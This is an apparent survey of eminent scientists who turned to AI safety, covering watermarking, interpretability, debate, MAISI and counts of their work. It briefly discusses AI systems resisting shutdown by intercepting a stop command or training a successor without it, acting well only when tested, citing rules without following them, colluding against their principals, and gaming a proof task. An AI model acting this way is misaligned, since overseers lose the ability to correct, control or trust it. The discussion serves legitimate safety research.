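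In OpenAI's own tests, the detector fell far short of the theorem. It caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter of the text cut it to 17%. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* reports that 20 words could be enough in theory, which fits the last row of the table above, but real prose is seldom as unpredictable as that would require.

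The watermark is the clearest example so far of an eminent recruit's idea reaching products that millions of people use. Aaronson probably doesn't deserve credit for watermarking as such, since he acknowledged that others had also thought of nudging a model's probabilities to leave a trace. He added a way to do it without lowering the quality of the text, which removed one of the main commercial objections. Even so, his employer did not use the watermark until a law left it little choice, and may then have used another form of it.

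Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment doubted that watermarking was part of their subject. They wanted to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone and cared much less about detecting undergraduate essays written with AI. Aaronson replied that most misuse of a language model he could think of, from propaganda to impersonation, requires hiding the model's involvement. He also thinks watermarking raises a deeper question about whether anyone can mark an AI so that its output is always recognisable, even after translation, which would require marking the ideas as well as the words. His argument about misuse is persuasive, but a watermark does not stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal.

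### What a theorist can say about a trained model

After leaving OpenAI, Aaronson used a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to start a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. By late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows and inviting alignment researchers to send him problems. He told his audience that after a few years he had a collection of problems on which theorists' perspective had helped or plausibly could, but still no systematic answer to what theorists can do.

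Several of these problems concern interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In a 2022 paper, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues argued from standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some kinds of model, even someone with full access to the trained weights cannot work out everything the model will do. Other cryptographers have since pointed out technical problems in the paper, and Aaronson thinks the matter needs more work.

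Aaronson had hoped that, if a model cannot find everything in its own weights, its developers could give it a secret stop command that it would be unable to locate and remove. This resembles the stop code that Russell wants. Aaronson later explained that the command might fail because a model could run inside other code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown order, or could train a successor that lacks the command.

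Impossibility results apply to the worst case, and ordinary trained networks may be much easier to understand. Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's student at MIT, asked a question closer to the typical case. Suppose a network takes a 20-bit input and produces ten numbers, and the output counts as bad if all ten are negative. With random weights, each number is negative about half the time, so any one input has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of a bad output. There are about a million possible inputs, so roughly 1,000 of them should be bad. A network with no bad inputs would be very unlikely unless something in its structure explained their absence.

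Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is that whenever a network has no bad inputs, there is an explanation in the form of evidence that a computer can check quickly and that distinguishes the network from about 99% of random networks. In the general version, the input has 2n bits and the output has n numbers, so a random network has about 2ⁿ bad inputs, and testing every input soon becomes impossible as n grows. If the conjecture is true, people could hope to verify, without trying every input, that a system never does some terrible thing. Aaronson suspects that it is false and that some networks avoid bad outputs for reasons nobody could ever make sense of. He likes the question because either answer would reveal something about the prospects for interpretability.

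Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate in Austin, have not settled it. They worked out for which random neural networks the question makes sense. Christiano had originally asked it about circuits built from reversible logic gates, because random neural networks are awkward. Many of them give almost the same output for every input, and then the two kinds of network are usually impossible to tell apart. Whether this happens depends on the activation function σ, the fixed curve that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, Aaronson and Dunbar proved that the outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if

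E[σ(x)] = 0, where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it fails the test, but a version with that constant subtracted passes. The theorem is technical work in the sense used here, although it is only a preliminary step toward answering the question Christiano asked.

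Another problem came from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that Christiano founded. Neyman wondered how much the full record of a model's training would help in explaining the model, and whether a short summary of that record would do as well. Aaronson found a possible counterexample in the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let the training record be an enormous number x and the trained model be bˣ mod N, the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. The task is to compute cˣ mod N for some other number c. A short summary of x is enough for every suitable c. If N is 15, for example, x = 1,003 can be replaced by its remainder on division by 8, which is 3. But nobody knows how to find such a summary for a large N without factoring N, which is hard enough that people base encryption on it. A good summary of a training run might therefore exist but be too hard to find.

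### Debate and interactive proofs

When OpenAI was recruiting Aaronson, its staff had talked about a different subject, interactive proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

In a standard example, the prover claims that two complicated diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier cannot check this itself, so it secretly chooses one diagram, scrambles it and asks the prover which one it was. If the diagrams are different, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. A theorem known as IP = PSPACE extends this kind of checking to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable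 amount of memory, even if solving it would take far longer than the verifier could wait. OpenAI's staff hoped that a person could question a superhuman AI in a similar way.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related idea, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Aaronson compares it to listening to physicists. He may not know whether to believe what one colleague says about wormholes, but he can judge better when another colleague tries to refute it.

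Debate can let a judge settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of a million numbers, and the judge has time to read only one number. The system defending a total must also state the sum of each half of the list. If the total is false but the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be false. The opponent points to that half, and the defender splits it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge looks up. A dishonest defender loses if the opponent always finds the false half, but an honest one can survive every round.

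The opponent must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, but a skilful liar might construct one whose flaw neither side can locate. The dispute also has to break into parts that the judge can eventually check. Sums can be broken down this way perfectly, and much of mathematics and programming fairly well. It is much less clear how to break down the claim that a company's new AI system will treat people well. In the experiments by Tegmark's students, the weaker side's success also depended heavily on which game it was playing.

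Aaronson said in 2025 that he still hoped to do something exciting with debate, but he described no result of his own on it. Debate had been the main reason for recruiting him three years earlier. The watermark was not part of the original pitch, which suggests that an organisation that hires a distinguished theorist for one problem may benefit from their work on another.

### Guarantees and definitions

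Aaronson regards recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things and publishing what works. He argues for theory because he fears that such methods will fail when people face a system more intelligent than themselves.

A chatbot that misbehaved in more than one in 1,000 conversations would pass 3,000 randomly chosen tests in a row less than 5% of the time. Passing them all is therefore evidence of a low failure rate, but only in conversations like those tested. Any chatbot that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. The tests cannot show whether it will behave the same way in new situations, or whether it behaved well because it recognised a test. Theorems from the 1980s explain when a system that has learned from examples will succeed on further examples of the same kind. Aaronson would like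 comparable theorems for unfamiliar conditions, because he thinks the alignment problem is, from one point of view, exactly this problem.

Proving a theorem requires an exact statement of what it guarantees, which is also the difficulty with guaranteed-safe AI. In weekly calls while Aaronson was at OpenAI, Sutskever would encourage his concrete projects and then ask for "the mathematical definition of goodness". Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it. Interactive proofs have the same difficulty, because the verifier must start with a precise claim. In his 2025 talk, Aaronson asked whether turning "this AI will be nice" into mathematics wasn't about 90% of the problem.

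The objection is hard to answer for good behaviour as a whole, and the theorists' record supports it. Their most useful result concerns whether the software chose these words with this key, a property that anyone can state exactly. The proof also treats the language model as a black box, so Aaronson never had to understand what the model was doing. Christiano's conjecture is precise because it replaces "does something terrible" with "produces ten negative numbers". A proof of it would be encouraging, but somebody would still have to identify which outputs of a real system are terrible.

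The case for theory is stronger where it shows the limits of other methods. A proof could show, given its assumptions, that interpreting a network is impossible, which no number of failed attempts could show. Such a proof could keep a company from relying on an inspection that cannot work, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide next month whether to release a model.

### Boaz Barak and Andrew Yao

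Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor known for his work in cryptography and complexity theory, has moved further from proofs than Aaronson. In one of his early contributions to AI safety, in 2023, he and five colleagues showed that no watermark can survive a determined attacker who can judge the quality of a text and make small random changes that preserve it. After enough of these changes, the watermark disappears while the text remains just as good. Aaronson names Barak among the theorists whose work on robust watermarks has gone well beyond his own.

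Barak joined OpenAI in 2024, and his work there has been mainly on training methods. He was a co-author of one called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It has roughly four steps:

1. Give a model the rules along with a request, and have it reason about how they apply.
2. Use another model, which can also see the rules, to select the best examples.
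3. Train the model on those examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the rules.

The rules are in ordinary English, so nobody has to define good behaviour mathematically. But the method is supported only by test results, without a guarantee, and a model could learn to cite the rules without being guided by them. Barak was as well qualified as almost anyone to look for a theorem, but he spent his time at the company on experiments. This suggests he thought he could be useful soon by doing experiments, though one career can't show that this was the better choice.

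Andrew Yao has contributed mainly through advocacy. He teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and won the 2000 Turing Award, partly for the theory of pseudorandom numbers on which schemes like Aaronson's depend. In October 2023 he, Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second, in Beijing the following March, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. Yao also co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others.

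Yao's involvement is especially valuable because very few scientists have comparable standing in both China and the West. Chinese officials can easily dismiss a warning from American and European professors as an attempt to hold their country back, and his signature makes that harder. This kind of work is also less hindered by the difficulty with definitions. Nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for a machine to seek power, but scientists from rival countries could agree that machines should not do so and leave the exact wording to later negotiations.

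## Case histories: pure mathematicians who turned to AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Scott Aaronson and the other theorists already studied computers when they took up AI safety, but Jacob Tsimerman worked on number theory and geometry. In 2021 he, Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar completed a proof of the André–Oort conjecture, which he had first worked on as a doctoral student. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns points with unusual arithmetic properties in high-dimensional spaces. If many of these points lie in the same region, there should be a geometric reason.

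Tsimerman had watched AI with growing concern for about a decade, according to Be Giant. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) was meant to answer people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how. It sorts possible events into five categories according to who intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems themselves. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one that fits.

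They illustrate the categories with stories. In the story about unintentional harm, robots win legal rights and take over most jobs, people become a poor minority, and solar panels bring in more money than crops. Most people starve, though nobody wanted them dead. In the story about states, rival countries program their drones to retaliate automatically, and each counterattack crosses another red line. In the story about companies, a robotics firm at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff.

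The list covers every case by construction but gives no probabilities. Critch and Tsimerman also deliberately left out solutions, because most raise the political question of who should hold the power to prevent such events. They wanted to make the danger easier to discuss in public, so this report counts the paper as advocacy. Critch had published a similar classification with Stuart Russell in 2023, so the approach probably came from Critch.

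### From OpenAI to a new institute

Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026, after two years of choosing projects with the prize committee in mind. By then he had stopped taking graduate students. He told Quanta that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and he feared preparing students for a career that might not exist.

At a press conference on 23 July he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him the next day as saying that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety "as much as I can". He had told the *Toronto Star* that the best place for him to work on the problem was inside a machine-learning laboratory.

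Tsimerman most likely never started at OpenAI or stayed only briefly, but it is hard to establish which. On 31 July BetaKit reported that he would leave Toronto for San Francisco in the coming weeks. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reported the founding of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) on 8 September, so if he worked at OpenAI at all before the announcement, it was for less than six weeks. Hemmadi wrote that he had taken leave from the university to work at the company, which could describe a job he had begun or one he had only accepted. Globes wrote as if he were already working there, but the same article quotes him as about to start. Jackson, who interviewed him after the institute's launch, wrote that he had founded it instead. Articles that place him at OpenAI mostly repeat the July announcement.

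His reason for changing plans is unclear. He and OpenAI do not seem to have quarrelled publicly, since he said on X that MAISI would work with OpenAI and with other laboratories and safety organisations. The institute also keeps part of what attracted him to a company, since it will be in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors there for a semester to learn from the people who build the most advanced models.

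MAISI is a non-profit with Tsimerman as scientific director. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, and it is looking for other donors. It plans to hire dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics. It will run seminars and working groups like a university department, and will publish lecture notes and blog posts when a journal would take too long. Tsimerman told Be Giant that he would be "thrilled to be scooped".

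The institute is still vague about what it intends to prove. Hemmadi describes a search for reusable ways to quantify AI's risks. According to Globes, Tsimerman is asking how to understand what AI systems are doing, how to make them get along with each other and with people, and how to prove that they are not secretly plotting. He has also spoken of proving that systems of many AI agents will not act in unintended ways. None of these is yet a statement that anyone could prove. "Not secretly plotting," for example, first needs a mathematical definition. Aaronson met the same difficulty when Ilya Sutskever asked him to define goodness.

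MAISI's first semester starts in January 2027, so nobody can judge its research before then. Visiting for one semester is a much smaller commitment for a tenured professor than changing careers, so filling the places should be easier than keeping the visitors in the field. A useful test would be how many of the first 30 visitors are still working on safety in 2029.

### What changed in 2026

Early in 2026, a high-school student asked Martin Hairer, a 2014 Fields medalist, whether AI would make mathematicians useless. Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he and several colleagues had just begun an experiment called First Proof, which tests AI on questions from their unpublished research.

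In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Tsimerman had tried the problem himself and called the result "a really impressive piece of work". In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. In August OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems.

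These results alarmed some mathematicians, but many of the more than 20 who spoke to Understanding AI's reporter at their main international congress that July were optimistic, at least about their own work in the near future. Some said that solving open problems is only one of the things mathematicians value. Mathematicians have little reason to leave for AI safety if they agree with *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), which argued in March that they should "own" the technology and use it to do the mathematics they love, but better.

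Tsimerman was already worried about AI when the breakthroughs came, since he and Critch had written their paper in 2025, but the breakthroughs probably made it easier for him to act on that worry. A mathematician who expects to go on proving important theorems for 30 years gives up a great deal by changing fields, but Tsimerman thought he had about two years left, so staying in mathematics had lost much of its appeal. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, turned to AI safety because he became afraid of AI itself when ChatGPT appeared.

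### Joining the companies

The same loss of confidence can lead people to join AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post, an academic mathematician wrote that researchers with decades of experience were going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction "for five minutes", and that many more would soon follow.

This is one person's testimony, and the post names nobody and gives no count. Its author also had an incomplete view of the profession, knowing of no other academic mathematician except Tsimerman who wrote about the danger. Yet Lionel Levine, who had written a survey on AI safety for mathematicians, replied in the same discussion. The claim is still plausible, since companies can offer mathematicians high salaries and access to the models that are overtaking them.

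The author's modest remedy was to persuade colleagues not to join the companies, which seemed much easier than turning them into alignment researchers. Private conversations had already convinced about 20 of them that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. But these colleagues knew and trusted the author, who expected the same approach to work less well on strangers. Vael Gates's interviews are also a reason for caution, because the researchers who accepted the arguments were not noticeably more interested in working on the problem.

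*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a more ambitious argument from an essay apparently by the mathematician Xiaoyu He. According to the essay, mathematicians have unusual leverage over AI risk because their field contributes to faster AI research, universities supply the companies with staff, and many safety problems are mathematical. Only the third reason gives mathematicians safety work to do. The first two support the forum author's advice at least as well as they support recruitment, because if mathematicians speed up AI by joining companies, they can help by staying away.

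### Problems for newcomers

Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson had earlier organised a six-week programme for mathematicians at the University of Sydney, from 3 November to 12 December 2025, to study what neural networks do and how they learn. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* explains that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a clear way to do so. The programme took place before the breakthroughs of 2026, which is further evidence that some of the interest preceded them.

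In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) arranges the subject by mathematical field so that readers can find their own. He wants AI systems to be legible (people can understand how they represent ideas), steerable (users can change their behaviour predictably) and cooperative. Each section ends with at least one open problem for a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety.

One problem builds on the program from MIRI's early workshops that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will. That program may search for a proof of any length, which no real program can do. Critch later analysed a version that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, and showed that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine asks how large k must be for a specific logical system. AI agents might use such reasoning with each other if a few thousand symbols suffice, but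 the theorem has little practical use if the number is astronomical. A low number would also carry a risk, since agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for.

Another problem concerns how to discover what an AI agent believes from what it does. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works only if a hidden condition is present, and treatment B only if it is absent. Experimenters set the chance of the condition to α, tell the agent, and raise α until it switches from B to A. If the agent believes that A then cures 90% of patients and B cures 60%, it switches when

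0.9 × α = 0.6 × (1 − α),

which gives α = 0.4. An observer who knows only that the agent wants to cure patients can work backwards. Switching at 0.4 means that the agent thinks A, when it can work, is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as effective as B. Further experiments reveal more of its beliefs.

Richens and Everitt turned this trick into a theorem. They proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of such changes, its choices almost always determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. This could matter for safety because an agent with a good goal can still do harm if its beliefs are false. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address.

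The theorem assumes that observers already know the agent's goal. Without further assumptions, they cannot infer both its goal and its beliefs from behaviour, because many combinations produce the same actions. The theorem also assumes unlimited, exact information about how the agent would choose. Levine asks how many experiments are enough when each shows only a single action. Answering this would be technical work in the sense used here, but it would leave open the hardest case, an agent whose goal nobody knows.

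Levine has put a larger collection of problems online, which anyone can add to or solve. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of them, in eight research agendas, while he was writing the survey. The collection is too new to judge by its results. In the LessWrong discussion where he announced it, readers doubted that such collections work. One thought that many alignment problems were either too vague or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. Levine's two problems are precise, so the greater risk is that someone will solve one without making any AI system safer. MIRI found in 2013 that people who treated its problems as puzzles made less useful progress than people who cared about safety.

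Levine writes that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems, and he doesn't claim that mathematics will be enough.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center has only eight employees and has recruited young theorists. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which relays a *New York Times* article, describes how the physicist Mike Winer joined in 2024. In February 2023 he was about 25 and would soon start work with the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He began reading about chatbots and was distressed for months by the thought that AI would beat him to every discovery. He then called a mental-health counsellor and a childhood friend who worked at the centre, and that friendship played a part in his recruitment. Winer was too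 junior to count as eminent here.

The centre wants to estimate the chance of disasters too rare to show up in testing. Suppose an AI system does something terrible once in a billion conversations. Testers who try a million conversations have about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it, but a company that handles a billion conversations a day should expect it about once a day.

Looking inside the system might help. In a very simplified case, the disaster happens only when three internal signals occur together, and each occurs once in 1,000 conversations. In a million tests each signal appears about 1,000 times, often enough to measure. If the signals are independent, the chance of all three together is

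(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion,

and testers can calculate it without ever seeing the disaster. But if the third signal always accompanies the first two, the true chance is one in a million. That is a thousand times higher, and a million tests would still miss it more than a third of the time. The estimate is therefore only as good as the explanation of how the signals depend on each other. A real model has up to trillions of parameters, and nobody knows which signals to look for.

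The centre's researchers hope that striking patterns inside AI systems have explanations, just as there is almost certainly a reason when a coin lands on the same side 1,000 times in a row. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of this idea. Winer has so far tested his ideas on small arrays of numbers that behave a little like AI models.

He is also recruiting. He told a group of visiting mathematicians from Berkeley that there was about a 50% chance that people would lose control of powerful AI within five years, a 22% chance that most people would die as a result, and a 1% chance that the centre would help to prevent it. He thought a 1% chance of saving humanity probably mattered more than anything else they could do. That argument depends heavily on the 1%, which nobody can check. If the true figure were one in a million, a talented mathematician might do more good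 doing something else.

### Is there time for human theorists?

Tsimerman's forecast is awkward for his own institute, MAISI, because if he is right, machines will soon prove theorems about AI safety better than the people he is recruiting. His two-year forecast period ends in July 2028, only 18 months after MAISI's first semester begins, and visitors will spend part of that time learning a new subject.

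Winer already does some of his research with AI. He asked ChatGPT to state one of his conjectures precisely, and 77 seconds later it had written two pages of research-level mathematics. It then spent more than two hours trying to prove the conjecture but produced only partial arguments, while he worked on another problem and supervised eight AI agents. He had to tell it not to use tricks that avoided the spirit of the question. Winer still chose the problem and judged the answer, but he did less of the proving himself.

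Choosing the problem may remain important for longer. Levine imagines an AI tool that gives a correct, machine-checked proof of a weaker inequality than the mathematician intended, because somebody defined the task badly. The same mistake in a safety proof could lead a company to release a dangerous system, and an automatic proof checker would not detect it. This is a good reason to involve mathematicians, but they would need to understand AI systems as well as be good at definitions. A Fields Medalist is certain to be good at definitions but may not understand AI systems.

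People may also lose the ability to check what machines produce. Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics who visited Winer, had spent weeks on the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October. He knew many of the problems and had worked on a few. He called the reasoning in the proofs "alien", and he already couldn't follow some of it. If safety proofs become this hard to follow, theorists will have to keep the statements being proved short enough for people to understand.

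## How many did technical work, and how many became advocates

Ten of the eminent researchers described so far turned to AI safety at least a year ago and are publicly identified with it. Seven of them have led technical work, five have become public advocates, and three have done both.

### Who counts

The count includes people who were eminent before they turned to AI safety and who turned by the end of November 2025. The year of each turn is when its first clear public sign appeared, such as a warning, a safety job, a new institute or a paper. Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud are borderline because they were less famous than the others.

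These counts exclude John Baez because he returned to other subjects after his week at MIRI. They also exclude people like Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who signed the 2015 open letter but whose later work is not described here. Shafi Goldwasser advises the Alignment Project and co-wrote a relevant paper in 2022, but she is still known mainly as a cryptographer. Including her might add one to the technical total.

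Because the count leaves these people out, seven in ten is not a success rate for recruiters.

Several others turned too recently to score:

- Jacob Tsimerman announced his move only in July 2026. His output since then has been mostly public argument, including Tsimerman's article in *Time* on 30 November.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli hold grants from the Alignment Project, which only launched in July 2025.
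- Lionel Levine published his survey for mathematicians in 2026.
- Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson ran their Sydney programme until December 2025, and it is too early to tell whether it changed their own research.

### The ten cases

A leading role means the person was first or senior author, ran the team, or had the original idea. Author lists and official pages determine most of the scores. For example, the computer-science bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper that Russell wrote with Benjamin Plaut and Juan Liévano-Karim on how a system can get safety guarantees by asking for help. The National Academy of Sciences' *Yoshua Bengio* lists his current posts as co-president and scientific director of LawZero and chair of the International AI Safety Report.

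| Person | Turn | Career stage | Route in | Technical work in a leading role | Used by others | Institution built | Main public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 2014 | Endowed chair | Self-converted | Yes: assistance games | Yes, in research | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Advocate of regulation |
| Max Tegmark | 2014 | Tenured professor | Probably self-converted | Yes: interpretability | Unknown | Future of Life Institute | Campaigner |
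| Scott Aaronson | 2022 | Professor | Hired | Yes: watermarking | Yes, in products | Research group in Austin | Researcher |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Professor, Turing Award | Self-converted | Yes: Scientist AI | Unknown | LawZero | Chair of international report |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Emeritus, Turing Award | Self-converted | None found | None found | Lecture series | Advocate |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2023 | Company chief scientist | Inside his own company | Unclear: one of 12 authors | Yes, in research | Safe Superintelligence | Chief executive |
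| Andrew Yao | 2023 | Professor, Turing Award | Unknown | None found | None found | International dialogues, jointly | Convener and advocate |
| Boaz Barak | 2023 | Professor | Hired in 2024 | Yes: limits of watermarks | Unknown | None found | Researcher |
| Roger Grosse | By 2023 | Mid-career professor | Company post | Yes: influence functions | Unknown | None found | Researcher |
| David Duvenaud | By 2024 | Mid-career professor | Company post | Yes: sabotage tests | Unknown | None found | Researcher |

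The table has no column for the share of working time spent on safety because it is unknown for all ten.

Five researchers became advocates: Russell, Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and Yao. The first three have also led technical work, as have Aaronson, Barak, Grosse and Duvenaud, who did not become advocates. Sutskever is in neither group. The three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton and Yao, all became advocates, but only Bengio has also led research on safety.

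Four people count as field-builders: Russell, Tegmark and Bengio, who founded institutes, and Aaronson, whose group trains new researchers. Counting Hinton and Yao would raise the total to six, since Hinton's lectures and Yao's dialogues also make the subject more respected. Counting Sutskever for his company would make seven, but the company has published nothing that other researchers could use.

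None of the ten clearly entered AI safety because an institute or funder courted them. This is only weak evidence that courting doesn't work, because the people most likely to have been drawn in that way, such as Bergemann and Morris, entered the field too recently to be included.

### How far the answer moves

Seven of the ten researchers have led technical work, and five are advocates. The difference is due to the two Toronto professors, Grosse and Duvenaud. Among the other eight, five have led technical work and five are advocates.

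Changing the definition of technical work makes a much larger difference. If it covers only people who led work that others have demonstrably built on, two are known to qualify. Aaronson does because Anthropic traces its watermark to his proposal, and Russell does because other researchers extended the off-switch game. Others have also built on the weak-to-strong experiment, but Sutskever's share of it is unclear. It is not known whether Tegmark, Bengio, Barak, Grosse and Duvenaud qualify, so the total could be as high as seven, or eight with Sutskever. It is very likely above two, since researchers in this field routinely reuse each other's methods, but finding the real figure would require tracing the later use of each result.

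Under a looser rule that counts any paper on AI safety, all ten researchers qualify. Hinton and Yao qualify through the 2024 *Science* article, although it is about policy and contains no new method. Excluding policy papers lowers the total to eight.

The number who did technical work therefore ranges from two to ten, depending on the rule used to count them. Most of the ten have done some safety research, but only a few have results that are known to be in use.

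### How small a share they are

These ten people are a tiny part of a field that has grown very quickly. For the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It labeled nine papers from 2019 as safety research (0.3% of that year's total) and 999 from 2026 (8.3%), with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come.

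*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The two counts give very similar shares, although they cover some of the same conferences and both relied on models from the same family. Both leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

Broader definitions give far larger totals. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period but was only about 2% of all AI research. ETO trained its classifier to include almost anything commonly linked to safety or security, so a paper on making an image classifier more robust might count.

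A later release, ETO's *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024 and gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. The earlier release put the American share at 30% of 45,000, or about 13,500. The American count should have risen, because the later release replaces 2018 with a more productive year. The classifier or the underlying database has probably changed, so comparing the two releases would give a misleading growth rate.

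Estimates of the number of people vary just as much:

- Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 authors at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 whose relevant papers were all on safety and not on ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper.
- A rough count of staff at known safety organisations gives about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them on technical problems. It is probably too low, because it misses many university researchers.

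By the second estimate, the ten would make up less than 1% of the full-time workforce even if they all worked on nothing else. Their direct share of published research must also be small. If each of the seven who led technical work had co-authored ten conference papers in 2026, which would be a lot, they would account for 70 of the 999.

Their institutions add somewhat more. The LessWrong post attributes 46 of roughly 2,300 safety papers to Bengio's institute, Mila, but describes its attribution of papers to universities and non-profits as generous. Mila also existed long before he turned to safety. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute appears as a funder in eight papers, compared with 120 for Open Philanthropy. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026 only 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the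 organisations that usually do the recruiting.

The eminent recruits may matter more in small subfields. Of the 2,328 papers counted in the same post, 657 are on interpretability and only 27 are on agent foundations, the theory of how ideal reasoners and decision-makers behave. A mathematician who wrote three good papers on agent foundations would noticeably enlarge that subfield, while three more would make little difference to the size of interpretability.

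### Why citation counts mislead

Famous researchers' citations mostly reflect their earlier work, so they are no fairer a measure than a tally of ten people. Bengio passed one million citations on Google Scholar in October 2025. Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) attributes the total to his deep learning research. A single paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images and text, accounts for about 105,000, according to Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025). The paper appeared nine years before Bengio turned to safety. He would rank far ahead of other safety researchers by total citations even without his work on safety.

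Semafor's article also shows how credit goes to famous researchers. It credits Bengio with pioneering these networks and mentions no one else, although the paper's first author was Ian Goodfellow, then a doctoral student in Montreal. A well-known name may also attract citations, because readers notice the paper sooner and trust it more. But well-known researchers often do write better papers, so it is hard to separate the effect of fame from that of quality.

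Counting only citations to safety papers would remove the earlier work, but a small share of papers would still receive most of the citations. In ETO's later release, 1,643 of the 11,829 American articles are among the most cited in the world for their year. They average 235 citations each, compared with 48 for all American articles. By these figures, about 14% of the articles received about two-thirds of the citations, so one popular paper can determine a researcher's rank.

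Long author lists also make it harder to measure each person's contribution. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the average AI preprint had about 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. For papers from industry, the average rose from about 4.6 to more than eight by 2024. Every author normally gets full credit for each citation, including someone who only commented on a draft. Dividing the credit equally would not help much, because authors rarely do equal work. Russell's dblp list counts the International AI Safety Report, which has dozens of contributors, as one publication, the same as the three-author paper on asking for help.

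Roytburg and Miller had a related reason for avoiding citations, which they considered a noisy sign of how readers had received a paper. They mapped co-authorship instead, which suited their question of whether safety and ethics researchers work together but cannot show who had the idea for a paper.

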